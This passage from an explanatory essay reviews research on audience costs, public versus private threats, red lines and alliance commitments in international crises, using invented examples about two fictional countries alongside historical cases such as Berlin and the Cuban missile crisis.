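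Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for evidence that the public punishes leaders for empty threats in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that favoured a softer policy punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, but there the public was already hawkish and had often pressed the leader to make the threat, so it is hard to tell whether he feared punishment for breaking his word or for rejecting the policy voters wanted.

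One reason they give is that leaders rarely make threats that would bind them. They cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, which found no threat that created a commitment the government did not already have. Clear ultimatums almost always came from governments that had already decided to fight. Other governments wanted to learn how far the adversary would go before they committed themselves, so they warned of unspecified "grave consequences" and left themselves excuses. A leader could say that the adversary's action was not the kind he had meant, that he had won a concession elsewhere, or that some minor measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, had carried out the threat.

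This helps reconcile the archival evidence with the experimental results. Trager and Vavreck found the largest audience cost when a president flatly promised that the military would protect a country, and their respondents read that promise alongside the president's failure to keep it. The 24-point penalty may be real, but it applies to a kind of statement that leaders seldom make unless they mean it.

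Snyder and Borghard also argue that a leader can lose standing by giving way whether or not he has made a threat. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. They quote Schelling's remark that someone who publicly declines a challenge to play has already played. If Tovia seizes the island, Marlanders may be furious with their president even if he never mentioned it, and their anger would give him a reason to fight that didn't come from any declaration.

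Marc Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, reached a similar conclusion from a dozen great-power crises that each involved at least one democracy and were settled without war. He reasoned that the mechanism can work only if the adversary understands that a democratic leader would find it hard to back down, so he looked for evidence that adversaries understood this. According to Slantchev's summary in a reply, when leaders did make such commitments, opponents ignored them, and other factors explained the outcomes better.

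Slantchev objects that part of this criticism targets a claim the theory does not make. Fearon usually used democracies as his example, but his model does not specify which governments can create audience costs, so a democracy that fails to create them does not refute it. Leaders' preference for vague language is also ambiguous evidence. A president who chooses his words carefully to avoid being caught making an empty threat apparently believes that being caught would hurt him. Snyder and Borghard reply that he avoids empty threats mainly because they are bad policy, whatever the voters think. Documents might settle this for a particular crisis, but only if they record the president's reasons.

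Trachtenberg also studied only crises that ended peacefully, so he could not have found the wars that Fearon's model predicts when both leaders have gone too far to retreat. His evidence bears more directly on whether public commitments win concessions, and on that question it is unfavourable to the theory.

The archives suggest that voters care more about the substance of a policy than about consistency, but they may still have reason to punish an empty threat. Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, argue that the costs citizens impose should be based on the outcomes they want, but need not directly reflect what they think of each action. A Marlander might be glad that her president avoided a war and still vote against him for making an empty threat, because a president who expects this punishment will be more careful about what he threatens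 and foreign governments will be more likely to believe him. It is unclear whether many voters think that far ahead.

### Inferring the cost from behaviour

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, took another approach to the selection problem. They modeled governments that anticipate audience costs, then estimated the costs that best explain what governments did. Because the model accounts for leaders avoiding retreats that would carry high audience costs, the rarity of such retreats is evidence about how large those costs are.

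The data cover 179 pairs of countries in each of the 180 months from 1993 to 2007. Each month, each government chooses peace, a crisis-level action (such as threatening force) or an attack. The more hostile of the two choices determines whether the pair starts the next month in peace, crisis or war. A country incurs its audience cost if it drops below the current level of hostility while its rival stays at that level or goes higher.

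Some invented figures show how behaviour can reveal the cost. Two countries are in similar disputes, and each faces a rival that keeps going half the time. The first country stands down in 50 per cent of months and the second in only 20 per cent. In the kind of model that Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco use, and leaving out the option of war, the probabilities obey

P(stand down) / P(continue) = exp(value of standing down − value of continuing).

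The ratio is 1 for the first country, so it values standing down and continuing equally. The ratio is one quarter for the second, so it values standing down about 1.39 units less than continuing. A country that stands down incurs the audience cost only if its rival continues, which happens half the time. If nothing else differs between the countries, the second's audience cost must therefore be about 2.8 units higher than the first's.

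A government's choice also depends on what it expects to happen later. It may accept a large audience cost today if it expects a lasting peace to follow, and refuse if it expects the quarrel to start again next month. The full model therefore estimates each government's expectations about its rival together with the audience costs. It also accounts for trade, military strength and the general harm war causes.

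The estimate for every country was a cost, although the method allowed for gains. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then sorted the countries by the characteristics that best predicted the size of the cost. The figures below are in the model's units, which cannot be converted into approval points.

| Type of government | Average audience cost |
|---|---|
| Democratic or mixed, with at least one rival state | 14 |
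| Democratic or mixed, no rival, directly elected executive | 17 |
| Democratic or mixed, no rival, executive not directly elected, free press | 17 |
| Democratic or mixed, no rival, executive not directly elected, no free press | 11 |
| Autocratic, with legal provisions for removing the executive | 12 |
| Autocratic, without such provisions | 8 |

Democracies have higher audience costs on average, as Fearon expected, but the correlation between these costs and a standard democracy score is weak, at 0.18. South Korea's audience costs are similar to North Korea's. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters who live under constant threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid war.

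They also calculated what would happen if one country's audience cost rose slightly. That country would back down less often in 78 per cent of cases, and its opponent would back down more often in 75 per cent. Leaders would take advantage of this by starting more disputes in 81 per cent of cases. But their opponent would start fewer in 84 per cent, and this effect is usually stronger. Peace would become more common in 65 per cent of cases, and in 80 per cent of pairs if both countries' costs rose together.

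For a government considering a red line, this is indirect evidence that deterrence tends to outweigh the added danger of being unable to retreat. It is indirect because the model treats the audience cost as a fixed characteristic of a country, which a single speech cannot change and whose size both governments know. If Snyder and Borghard are right that authoritarian governments misread democratic politics, a real increase in the audience cost would deter them less than the model predicts.

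The model also defines the cost broadly. A country incurs it by standing down first, even if it never threatened anything, and the cost could come from voters, generals or foreign governments. A country that achieves its aims and stops shooting counts as backing down if its enemy keeps firing. Someone who believes that voters don't care about broken promises could therefore accept all these estimates. They suggest that standing down first is costly, but they don't identify how much of the cost comes from having made a public threat.

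### Audiences without elections

The estimates put autocracies with legal provisions for removing the executive, such as China, not far below democracies that have a rival. Surveys in China suggest that an authoritarian government can face something like an audience cost. Li and Chen (2018) ran experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults and found that empty threats led to substantial disapproval of the government, because people worried about damage to China's international reputation. Li and Chen also collected evidence that Chinese citizens, who can't vote their leaders out, have several other ways to express disapproval.

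*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two experiments about China's territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding people of recent events. Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of what Weiss and Dafoe call bluster, meaning vague threats that turn out to be empty. In Trager and Vavreck's American experiment, a vague threat still lowered approval of the president by about 15 points. If the Chinese result holds outside a survey, Beijing can gain support at home by sounding tough without committing itself to anything, and foreign governments should not take such statements as evidence that Beijing is bound to act.

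In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) argues that an authoritarian government can show resolve by allowing nationalist protests against a foreign country. This may work better than a speech, because the protests could turn against the government and are difficult and risky to suppress. A foreign government can therefore learn something from whether the police let crowds gather, even if it can't tell how much the Chinese public would mind a broken threat.

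## Public and private threats compared

Governments deliver many serious warnings in private, although the reasoning in Fearon's models suggests that adversaries should give them little weight. Voters can't punish a leader for dropping a threat they never heard about, so a private threat doesn't commit the leader to act, and a bluffer could make it just as easily. Some leaders have nevertheless asked adversaries to trust the private channel above any other. In May 1972 President Nixon told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to rely on what he said "in private channel" and not on what anyone else told him, according to minutes that Framel (2023) quotes in *Assessing Credibility*.

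### Yielding without an audience

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) presents a game in which both the threatening government and its target have a domestic audience. Making a threat publicly adds to its credibility, but it also makes compliance harder, because the target's citizens will see their leader capitulate. Kurizaki shows that a private threat of limited credibility can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one.

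Some invented figures show how. Tovia has put a survey team on a reef near the island, and Marland wants the team gone. The reef is worth 20 to Tovia and an attack would cost it 50. After a private threat, Tovia thinks Marland would attack half the time. Refusing would then cost Tovia 25 on average and complying would cost 20, so it complies, with 5 points to spare. After a public ultimatum, Tovia puts the chance of an attack at 90 per cent, so refusing would cost 45. But complying now also disgraces Tovia's leader, which costs him another 20, or 40 in all. Tovia complies again, and again with 5 points to spare. In general it complies if

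p × C > V + h,

where p is the chance of an attack, C the cost of one, V the value of the reef and h the humiliation, which is zero in private. Going public helps Marland only if it raises p by more than h/C, which here is 0.4. Anger among Tovia's citizens at the public threat would push h up further.

The two threats have different results when Tovia refuses. Suppose Marland doesn't know what the reef is worth to Tovia, and any value from 0 to 50 is equally likely. Tovia complies with either threat if the value is below 25, so it refuses half the time. Marland then attacks half the time if the threat was private and nine tenths of the time if it was public, so the overall chance of war is 25 per cent with a private threat and 45 per cent with a public one. The private threat lowers the risk of war, but Tovia keeps the reef 25 per cent of the time instead of 5.

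Kurizaki writes that secrecy works despite its "informational inefficacy". Tovia learns little about Marland's resolve from a private message, so the threat works only if Tovia already thinks an attack fairly likely. If it put the chance at 30 per cent, its expected loss from refusing would be only 15, and it would keep the reef. Tovia must also be able to comply without anyone noticing. Its leader can quietly recall a survey team that few people knew about, but not a garrison that has been in the newspapers for a month. Secrecy therefore suits deterrence better than compellence, because a government that has been deterred has no visible retreat to explain.

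Kurizaki's historical case is the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada, which became urgent after prospectors found gold in the Klondike in 1896. Canada, whose foreign relations Britain still conducted, claimed inlets that gave access to the goldfields. In 1903 Britain and the United States set up a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and the Lord Chief Justice of England, Lord Alverstone. President Theodore Roosevelt privately warned British ministers through a letter to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who was visiting England and showed it to the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain. Roosevelt wrote that if the tribunal deadlocked, he would ask Congress for authority to run the line where the United States claimed it, whatever Britain and Canada thought.

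Alverstone voted with the Americans. The British government had received no public ultimatum, so it could present the outcome as a legal ruling. The tribunal's two Canadian members refused to sign the award. The case fits Kurizaki's argument, but we can't tell from it whether the threat decided the vote, because the American claim to the inlets was also legally strong.

### Why a costless threat can still inform

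In Kurizaki's account, a private threat works even if it reveals very little, but other theorists argue that it does reveal something. Anne Sartori's argument, in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) and the book *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), is based on a government's reputation for honesty. An adversary that catches a government bluffing will discount what that government says in later disputes. A government that expects to need diplomacy again therefore has a reason to concede a minor issue instead of bluffing, so that others will believe it over a major one.

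Suppose a successful bluff over the reef would gain Marland 20 and would work 60 per cent of the time. If Tovia exposes the bluff, Marland loses 40 over the following years because nobody believes its warnings. Bluffing is then worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40, or −4, so Marland stays silent unless it means to fight. If a successful bluff would gain 30 instead, bluffing would be worth 2 and Marland would try it. On this argument, an adversary should be most suspicious of a threat when the prize is large compared with the value to the speaker of being believed later.

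This mechanism does not depend on voters, because Tovia can remember whether a threat was true even if Marland made it in an embassy rather than on television. But a failed private bluff damages Marland's credibility only with Tovia, while a public one damages it with every government that heard it. Sartori's logic explains why private threats can carry weight, though public ones still seem to have some advantage.

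Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat can hurt the government making it by damaging its relationship with the target. The target sees that government differently afterward, and the two may fall out over matters unrelated to the dispute. If Marland threatens Tovia, for example, Tovia might cancel a trade agreement or look for an ally against Marland. A government that knows this and threatens anyway is probably resolved, so even a private threat conveys information. The argument works best for states with good relations, because governments that already expect the worst of each other risk little by making one more threat.

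Secrecy can also spare both sides a contest in public promises that leaves them worse off. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2005) shows how this can happen when two leaders are dividing a prize and each can win a larger share by making a pledge to his own voters. Suppose Marland and Tovia would split a fishing ground 50–50 if neither leader promised his voters anything. If only one promises to bring home 60, he gets it and the other gets 40. If both promise 60, they can't both get it, so they settle on half each and each loses 5 for breaking his word, which leaves each with 45.

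Each leader does better by making the promise, getting 60 instead of 50 if the other stays quiet and 45 instead of 40 if the other also promises. So both promise and get 45 each, although they would have got 50 each by staying quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises when the two leaders would suffer roughly similar penalties for breaking a promise. Tarar and Leventoğlu offer it as a reason for secret negotiations. The secrecy has to bind both leaders, because either would gain by making a public promise first.

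### The Berlin documents

There are thus theoretical reasons to expect either public or private threats to be more effective. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, compared the two in the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. American, British and French forces held West Berlin, more than 100 miles inside Communist territory. In November 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly gave them six months to leave, or he would give East Germany control of the access routes to the city. He let that deadline lapse and issued a second ultimatum in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August, and in October Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart.

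Katagiri and Min expected private messages to work better than public ones because officials are busy and public statements are noisy. Between 1958 and Kennedy's death, American monitors recorded more than 10,700 Soviet public statements about Berlin, but only 13 of the National Security Council's 172 meetings explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. A public statement also has to serve several audiences, so the adversary can't be sure which parts are meant for him. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration raised the alert level of American forces to impress Moscow, but many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate. Private letters avoid some of these problems. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev in 1961 that their letters could be "free from the polemics of the 'cold war' debate".

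The study needed a record of each kind of signal and a separate record of what the White House made of them.

| What Katagiri and Min measured | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actions | *New York Times* reports | 91 events |
| Private Soviet statements | Classified State Department cables | 3,977 documents |
| Public Soviet statements | Translations by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, part of the CIA | 10,715 documents |
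| American assessments of Soviet resolve | White House papers | 3,726 documents |

They divided the documents into 300-word passages and read about 1,900 of them. They recorded whether each Soviet passage conveyed a willingness to use force over Berlin, including by closing the access routes, and whether each White House passage showed that officials perceived such willingness. They then used these judgements to train a random forest, a statistical model that combines the results of many simple decision rules. The model estimated from the words in each remaining passage how likely it was to express resolve. This gave them weekly counts of private threats, public threats and expressions of White House concern, which they compared over about 300 weeks. Their main analysis allowed for the tendency of concern in one week to carry over into the next.

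In an average week, about 2.5 White House documents expressed concern about Soviet resolve. The table shows how much one more signal raised that number, counting only statements by senior Soviet officials. The version that also controls for American elections, other disputes with Moscow and the change of president gives the lower figure for actions and private threats and the higher figure for public threats.

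| One additional signal | Immediate rise in White House concern | Long-run rise |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| Private threat | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| Public threat | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

On these estimates, adding one document to the White House files took about three hostile actions, five to eight private threats by senior officials or 14 to 23 public ones. When Katagiri and Min included statements by lesser officials and the Soviet press, the long-run effect of a private threat fell to 1.6–2.6 per cent, and the effect of a public one was slightly below zero. They conclude that scholars may have overstated the importance of choosing between public and private statements, since neither had much effect on the White House.

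The ranking of private above public threats is also less certain than it appears in the table. Katagiri and Min can be fairly confident that senior officials' private threats had some effect, but their estimate for public threats by the same officials is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as that of private threats.

Private and public statements also differed in content. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean a passage more probably expressed willingness to use force, senior officials' private statements averaged between 0.46 and 0.48 and their public ones between 0.31 and 0.37. Counting only passages that scored above 0.5 removes some of this difference but perhaps not all of it. Private threats may have worried the White House more because they were blunter. Public statements also varied more, as Katagiri and Min had predicted. This was still true from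 June to November 1961, the most dangerous months, when one might expect a government's statements to be more consistent. That period has too few weeks to show whether public or private statements had more effect.

Katagiri and Min attribute a rise in White House concern in the same week as a private threat to that threat, although another event could have caused both. Their findings largely held when they used the previous week's signals instead. The count of worried documents is also an imperfect measure of belief, and it doesn't show whether Washington became more willing to give way or whether the threats were true. In September 1962 the West German ambassador in Moscow, Hans Kroll, had a long talk with Khrushchev and came away convinced that the Soviet leader would sign a peace treaty with East Germany soon after the American elections in November, ending Western occupation rights in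 Berlin. The model classed the American cable about this conversation as a private threat, but Khrushchev never signed the treaty.

The largest limit of Katagiri and Min's study is that it covers only one crisis and one sender. If Fearon is right that authoritarian governments have weaker domestic audiences, Soviet public threats should have carried little weight anyway, and a democracy's might have carried more. The category of actions is also narrow, since in 81 of the 91 events Soviet or East German forces held up military convoys or other transports. Katagiri and Min accept that an unmistakable public threat can outweigh a private one, but think such threats are rare.

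Framel read the record of the Cuban missile crisis for the same purpose and came to a milder conclusion. Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew the other might bluff in private, but thought the other's private messages were closer to his real position than his public ones. Both struggled to make themselves believed, publicly or privately. Framel found that the public and private messages seldom differed much and that each kind affected how the leaders interpreted the other kind. Framel's study is a master's thesis about the same two governments in the same years, so it adds only a little to the Berlin evidence.

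### Why survey respondents see it differently

In survey experiments, by contrast, public threats appear slightly more credible. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,203 Americans. In a conjoint experiment, respondents judge invented cases whose features the researcher varies at random, so that the effect of each feature can be measured separately. Here they estimated how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both public and private threats raised their estimates, but public threats raised them slightly more. The size of the public threats' effect depended on conditions inside the threatening country. The author takes these results as evidence that respondents had audience costs in mind.

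Another conjoint experiment varied whether a threat was public or private, how precise it was, and how the leader justified it. It found almost no evidence that public or private delivery affected credibility. Precise threats were more credible, and threats justified by the need to protect a reputation were less credible. If governments can be more explicit in private, as Michaels argues, they may gain more from precision than they lose by keeping the threat secret.

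The experiments and the archives can both be right, because respondents read every threat in an experiment, while officials overlook most of what foreign governments publish. Suppose that reading a public threat raises an official's estimate of the chance of an attack by 12 percentage points, and reading a private one raises it by 10. If he reads one in five public threats and nine in ten private ones, the average public threat raises his estimate by 2.4 points and the average private one by 9. An experiment would then show a small advantage for public threats, while archival research would show a large advantage for private ones.

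Respondents also don't have to decide whether to give way, so a survey that asks only about credibility misses Kurizaki's point that a private threat is easier to obey. An experimenter can keep the content of a threat the same in public and in private, whereas the Soviet government could vary it. More archival evidence would help settle how much each difference matters, but Gill and Spirling point out that theories about secret communication are easier to propose than to test. Leaders' private information is hidden by definition, and for recent crises it usually remains hidden.

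### Two warnings, in 1914 and 2022

A private channel doesn't help a government that hasn't decided what to say. In late July 1914, Germany wanted to know whether Britain would fight if a war in the Balkans spread to France. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, could not say because the cabinet had not agreed. On 29 July, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, he privately warned the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that if France became involved, Britain might have to make up its mind quickly and could not stand aside for long. Berlin had meanwhile received a more comforting private report from the Kaiser's brother, Prince Henry, who said King George V had told him Britain would try to keep out and remain neutral.

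Grey's warning had an effect. After Lichnowsky's report arrived, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pressed Vienna to accept mediation. But by then Austria-Hungary was already at war and Russia was about to mobilise. Britain entered the war on 4 August, after German troops crossed into Belgium.

Historians still disagree about whether a clear warning a week earlier would have stopped Germany. Grey could hardly have given one in public, since the same cabinet would have had to approve it. But a public declaration would have required ministers to agree on one wording, and German leaders could not so easily have relied on the king's remark to a visiting prince instead. Katagiri and Min found noise in Soviet public statements, but in this case the noise came through private channels.

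In September 2022 the United States warned Russia both publicly and privately against using nuclear weapons. Russian troops were losing ground in Ukraine, and President Vladimir Putin had said that Russia would use all the means available to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said on television that any use of nuclear weapons would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia, and that American officials had spelled out in private what those would be. In November the CIA director, William Burns, repeated the warning to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Naryshkin, in Ankara.

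Keeping the details private let Washington be specific with Moscow without telling American voters which response to expect. It also let Putin hold back without appearing to obey a published ultimatum. But Biden still risked public disapproval if he did nothing, because Sullivan had told the public that the consequences would be catastrophic, and Trager and Vavreck's respondents punished a president for an empty threat even when it was vague.

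Russia used no nuclear weapons in the months that followed, but this is weak evidence that the warnings worked. Putin may never have intended to use nuclear weapons. They might have gained him little on the battlefield, and China and India had also made their disapproval known. Even if the warnings did deter him, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the public or the private ones mattered more.

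### What happens when the secret gets out

A private threat protects Tovia's leader only as long as it stays secret. In the reef example, Tovia loses 20 by complying and 25 by refusing. If news of the threat leaks, complying also humiliates its leader, which adds a loss of 20. When the chance of a leak is above one in four, his average loss from complying exceeds 25, so he refuses. The risk of a leak therefore makes Marland's private threat harder to obey without making it more credible.

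*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, models what leaks do over a longer period. The secret messages in the model are assurances of peaceful intent, which limits what it can show about threats, although a target will comply with a threat only if an assurance comes with it. In each period, members of two groups meet and choose peace or conflict. Some groups always fight. Others prefer peace if they expect it from the other side, but each member remembers only one past encounter and may remember it wrongly. A member who recalls a hostile act can pay to send a private reassurance. Groups that always fight sometimes send the same message, so the recipient is only just willing to trust it.

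Private messages make conflicts between peaceable groups less likely to start but don't affect how long they last. A conflict ends only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens 20 per cent of the time, the average conflict lasts five periods, with or without messages.

When a private reassurance leaks, it becomes a public record. Later members may then trust each other permanently if the reassurance led to peace, or distrust each other permanently if conflict followed. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov show that even a small chance of leaks can lengthen conflicts in this way. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance in each period of a conflict that someone sends a reassurance, and a 10 per cent chance that any such message leaks, there is roughly a one in five chance that a failed reassurance becomes public by the time the conflict would otherwise have ended. They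 recommend private channels unless the public can be relied on to rally behind the first success, in which case open pledges do better.

In the model, leaks happen at random, so successes and failures are equally likely to leak. Real leaks are often deliberate. A Tufts University event report on mediation, which discusses the American talks with Russia and Ukraine, warns that heavy reliance on secrecy can invite strategic leaks, true or false, that disrupt negotiations. An official who wants the talks to collapse has a motive to leak failures but not successes. If such officials do most of the leaking, the public record will contain a larger share of failures than the private exchanges did, and lasting distrust becomes more likely than in the model.

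## Conditional and unconditional wording

Once a government has decided whom to warn, it has to choose its words, and both its adversary and its ally will study them. Suppose the island is now an independent country that Marland has promised to defend. Tovia will look for gaps in the promise, and the islanders will try to work out how much trouble they can cause and still count on Marland's help.

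Tovia will find an unconditional promise easiest to believe because it leaves Marland no excuse for breaking it. But it also creates moral hazard, the tendency of people who are insured against a risk to take less care to avoid it. In *Constructing International Security* (2012), the political scientist Brett Benson argues that moral hazard explains much of the variation in governments' promises, including why many governments promise less than textbook deterrence theory recommends.

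### Restraining an ally and an adversary

Some invented figures illustrate the difficulty. The islanders are considering seizing fishing grounds from Tovia, which is equally likely to give way or fight. If Tovia gave way, they would gain 20 points. If it fought, they would lose 60 points alone but only 10 with Marland's help. If they are sure of that help, seizing the grounds has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10, or 5 points, so they go ahead. If they are sure Marland will stay out, the expected value is −20. They break even if they believe the chance of help is 80 per cent.

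Tovia would gain 30 by conquering the island if Marland stayed out, and lose 40 if Marland fought, so it attacks if it puts the chance that Marland will fight below about 43 per cent. If everyone puts that chance between 43 and 80 per cent, Marland's promise restrains both sides, while a certain promise restrains only Tovia. This range disappears if Tovia wants the island badly enough. If conquest were worth 200, Tovia would attack unless it put the chance above 83 per cent, and no level of uncertainty would restrain both sides.

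Marland could instead promise to fight for the islanders only if Tovia starts the war. Tovia would then expect to face Marland if it attacked, and the islanders would expect to fight alone if they attacked, so neither would attack. For this to work, Marland must be able to tell who started the war. Benson concludes that the choice between a conditional commitment and an ambiguous one depends partly on how well the defender can observe the hostilities that lead to war.

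The Eisenhower administration had this problem in 1954, when Communist China began shelling Quemoy, an island just off the mainland held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists. Both sides had attacked each other among the offshore islands, so Washington would have struggled to assign blame for a new clash, and Chiang had a motive to provoke one. The defence treaty signed that year covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, and would extend to other islands only if both governments later agreed. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the approach "deterrence by uncertainty". Schelling used Quemoy as an example of a visible loophole that makes a threat less credible. Benson answers that Schelling and Fearon both left the ally's behaviour out of their reasoning, and that a weaker promise can make sense when one accounts for that behaviour.

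A bolder ally can also be an advantage. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay argue that an aggressor may hold back because its target, expecting help, is more willing to fight. Islanders who would have surrendered to Tovia without an ally might now resist, and that might deter Tovia from attacking. The danger in the invented case comes from the fishing grounds, whereas an ally content with what it has may use its new confidence only to defend itself.

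### What alliance treaties promise

In an earlier article, *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), Benson tested whether the wording of alliances is related to conflict. He sorted 319 commitments from 1816 to 2000 by whether the allies wanted to change or preserve the status quo, and by what would oblige them to fight.

Benson uses "conditional" in an unusual way. He codes a promise to fight if Tovia attacks as conditional because it names a trigger, even if it allows no exceptions after an attack. The deterrent commitments he codes as unconditional name no particular act, so an ally that feels threatened can strike first and still claim help. He classifies promises with escape clauses separately, as probabilistic.

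| Benson's category | What the allies promise | Number | Estimated change in the chance of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional compellent | Help in any war, as in the 1939 Pact of Steel between Germany and Italy | 33 | Up 249% |
| Conditional compellent | Force if the target rejects a demand, as when Britain and France told the Dutch to leave Belgian territory in 1832 | 19 | No clear change |
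| Unconditional deterrent | Help against a threat, even before any attack, as in the 1948 Soviet–Romanian treaty against Germany | 64 | Up 25% |
| Conditional deterrent | Help if the adversary attacks | 139 | Down 18% |
| Probabilistic deterrent | Possible help, as in the 1882 Triple Alliance, which excluded wars that a member had provoked | 64 | No clear change |

The last column gives the change in the chance of a dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of military force. For the compellent categories, this is a dispute started by a member of the alliance, and for the deterrent ones, a dispute started by an outsider with a member. Without an alliance of the relevant kind, the chance that one given country would start a dispute with another in a given year was 0.63 per cent. An unconditional compellent alliance raised it to 2.2 per cent. A conditional deterrent alliance lowered it to 0.52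 per cent, or about one fewer dispute in 900 years for each pair of countries.

That average effect is small, but the effect was larger for weak countries with strong allies. When a major power promised to defend a minor one against attack, the chance of a violent dispute fell by 39 per cent. Unconditional deterrent alliances between major powers, however, were associated with a 174 per cent increase in violent attacks on their members. One possible reason is Schelling's point that an enemy who expects to be attacked may attack first.

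The alliances may not have caused these differences. Governments that are planning a war look for partners, which could explain much of the 249 per cent, and governments that expect to be attacked sign whatever alliances they can get in time. Benson acknowledges this problem. The finding on conditional compellent alliances rests on only 35 yearly observations and a single dispute, because these alliances usually ended once the demand was settled. The deterrent estimates also do not test moral hazard directly, because they count attacks on the protected country and not provocations by it.

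Sorting alliances into these categories requires judgement. Benson's article counts 64 unconditional deterrent alliances and 64 ambiguous ones, while his book, published a year later, counts 74 and 46. Both count 139 conditional deterrent alliances. These are the only alliances in the study associated with fewer disputes overall, which favours naming an attack as the trigger and leaving no way to avoid the commitment once an attack occurs.

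### When a line looks like permission

Naming a trigger can give what Michaels calls a green light to everything short of it. A nuclear programme offers many places to draw the line, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Altman and Miller examine the weak points in each line that a country could use to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic 2016) considers a line drawn at a nuclear test. Other countries can hardly mistake a test, and most countries that built nuclear weapons carried one out. But a country could enrich uranium on a large scale before it reached that point and remain within the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel acquired weapons without ever openly testing one, and when India described its 1974 test as peaceful, the world reacted mildly.

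An earlier line would leave less room for this, but it could also backfire. A government that others already treat as guilty for enriching uranium has less to lose by going on to build a bomb. Lebovic thinks many of the arguments for drawing the line at testing are sound, partly because a country that has tested a device may still need years to turn it into a deliverable weapon. His main complaint is that arguments about where to put the line distract policymakers from what the other government wants, since a gap in the line matters only if that government has a reason to exploit it.

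A precise threat can also help the adversary judge what it would suffer by crossing the line. As Russian troops gathered near Ukraine in late 2021, Western governments made threats ranging from unspecified "severe consequences" to economic sanctions. Michaels finds that the threats hardly grew stronger as the Russian force grew. When NATO mentioned military consequences, it limited them to defending its own members' territory. Russia could reasonably conclude that NATO troops would not fight for Ukraine. Vaguer language might have left more doubt, but Russia might not have believed it, and NATO governments did not want their own statements to draw them into a war with a nuclear power.

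### Clear demands and vague consequences

The political scientist Dan Altman also examined eleven red lines from the Cuban missile crisis, using declassified American and Soviet records. He traced how officials worded the lines, how the other side understood them and what happened after violations. This let him check two popular beliefs, that deterrence requires an unambiguous line and that a government loses credibility if it fails to punish a violation.

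On the first, he found that governments often combined a clear demand with a vague consequence. On 4 September 1962, for example, President Kennedy listed what the Soviet Union must not have in Cuba, including offensive ground-to-ground missiles, and added only that otherwise "the gravest issues would arise". Because the consequence was vague, he could consider an air strike, an invasion or a blockade without contradicting himself when American aircraft photographed the missiles in October. His later pledge of full retaliation for any missile fired from Cuba, unusually, stated both the trigger and the response.

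Altman cites data on threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000 that show a similar pattern. Of these threats, 74 per cent made a specific demand, but only 47 per cent specified the consequence. Threats with specific demands also succeeded more often. This correlation is only suggestive, since a government may find it easier to be specific when it is asking for something small. A clear demand adds less where a border or another obvious landmark already marks the line.

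Trager and Vavreck found that a president loses less support by abandoning a vague threat, so vagueness about the consequence probably makes the speaker somewhat less credible.

On the second belief, Altman argues that a violation opens a short "window of credibility". The violator does not yet know whether it will be punished, so the other side can offer to hold back in exchange for a concession. Suppose Tovian troops have landed on the island, and Tovia would lose 20 by leaving and 50 if Marland retaliated. In the first few days Tovia puts the chance of retaliation at 60 per cent, so its expected loss from staying is 30 and it would rather leave. After a quiet month it puts the chance at 10 per cent, so the expected loss falls to 5 and it stays. Marland therefore has to make its offer early, and Tovia has to believe that it will not be attacked if it leaves.

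The end of the missile crisis fits this account. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy did not retaliate. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about the pressure on the president to shoot back, and the next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. How much the shootdown affected his decision is uncertain. Khrushchev's son gave it more weight than Khrushchev did in his memoirs. The United States had also offered not to invade Cuba and, in secret, to remove its missiles from Turkey.

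Other violations brought no such concession. Kennedy's September statement had also ruled out an organised Soviet combat force in Cuba, yet about 41,000 Soviet troops were there. Most eventually left, but Altman attributes this more to Moscow's worsening relations with Fidel Castro than to American threats. He also suspects that fear of nuclear war may lead governments to word their red lines more vaguely and enforce them less aggressively, so the findings may not apply to disputes with less at stake.

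### Britain's guarantee to Poland

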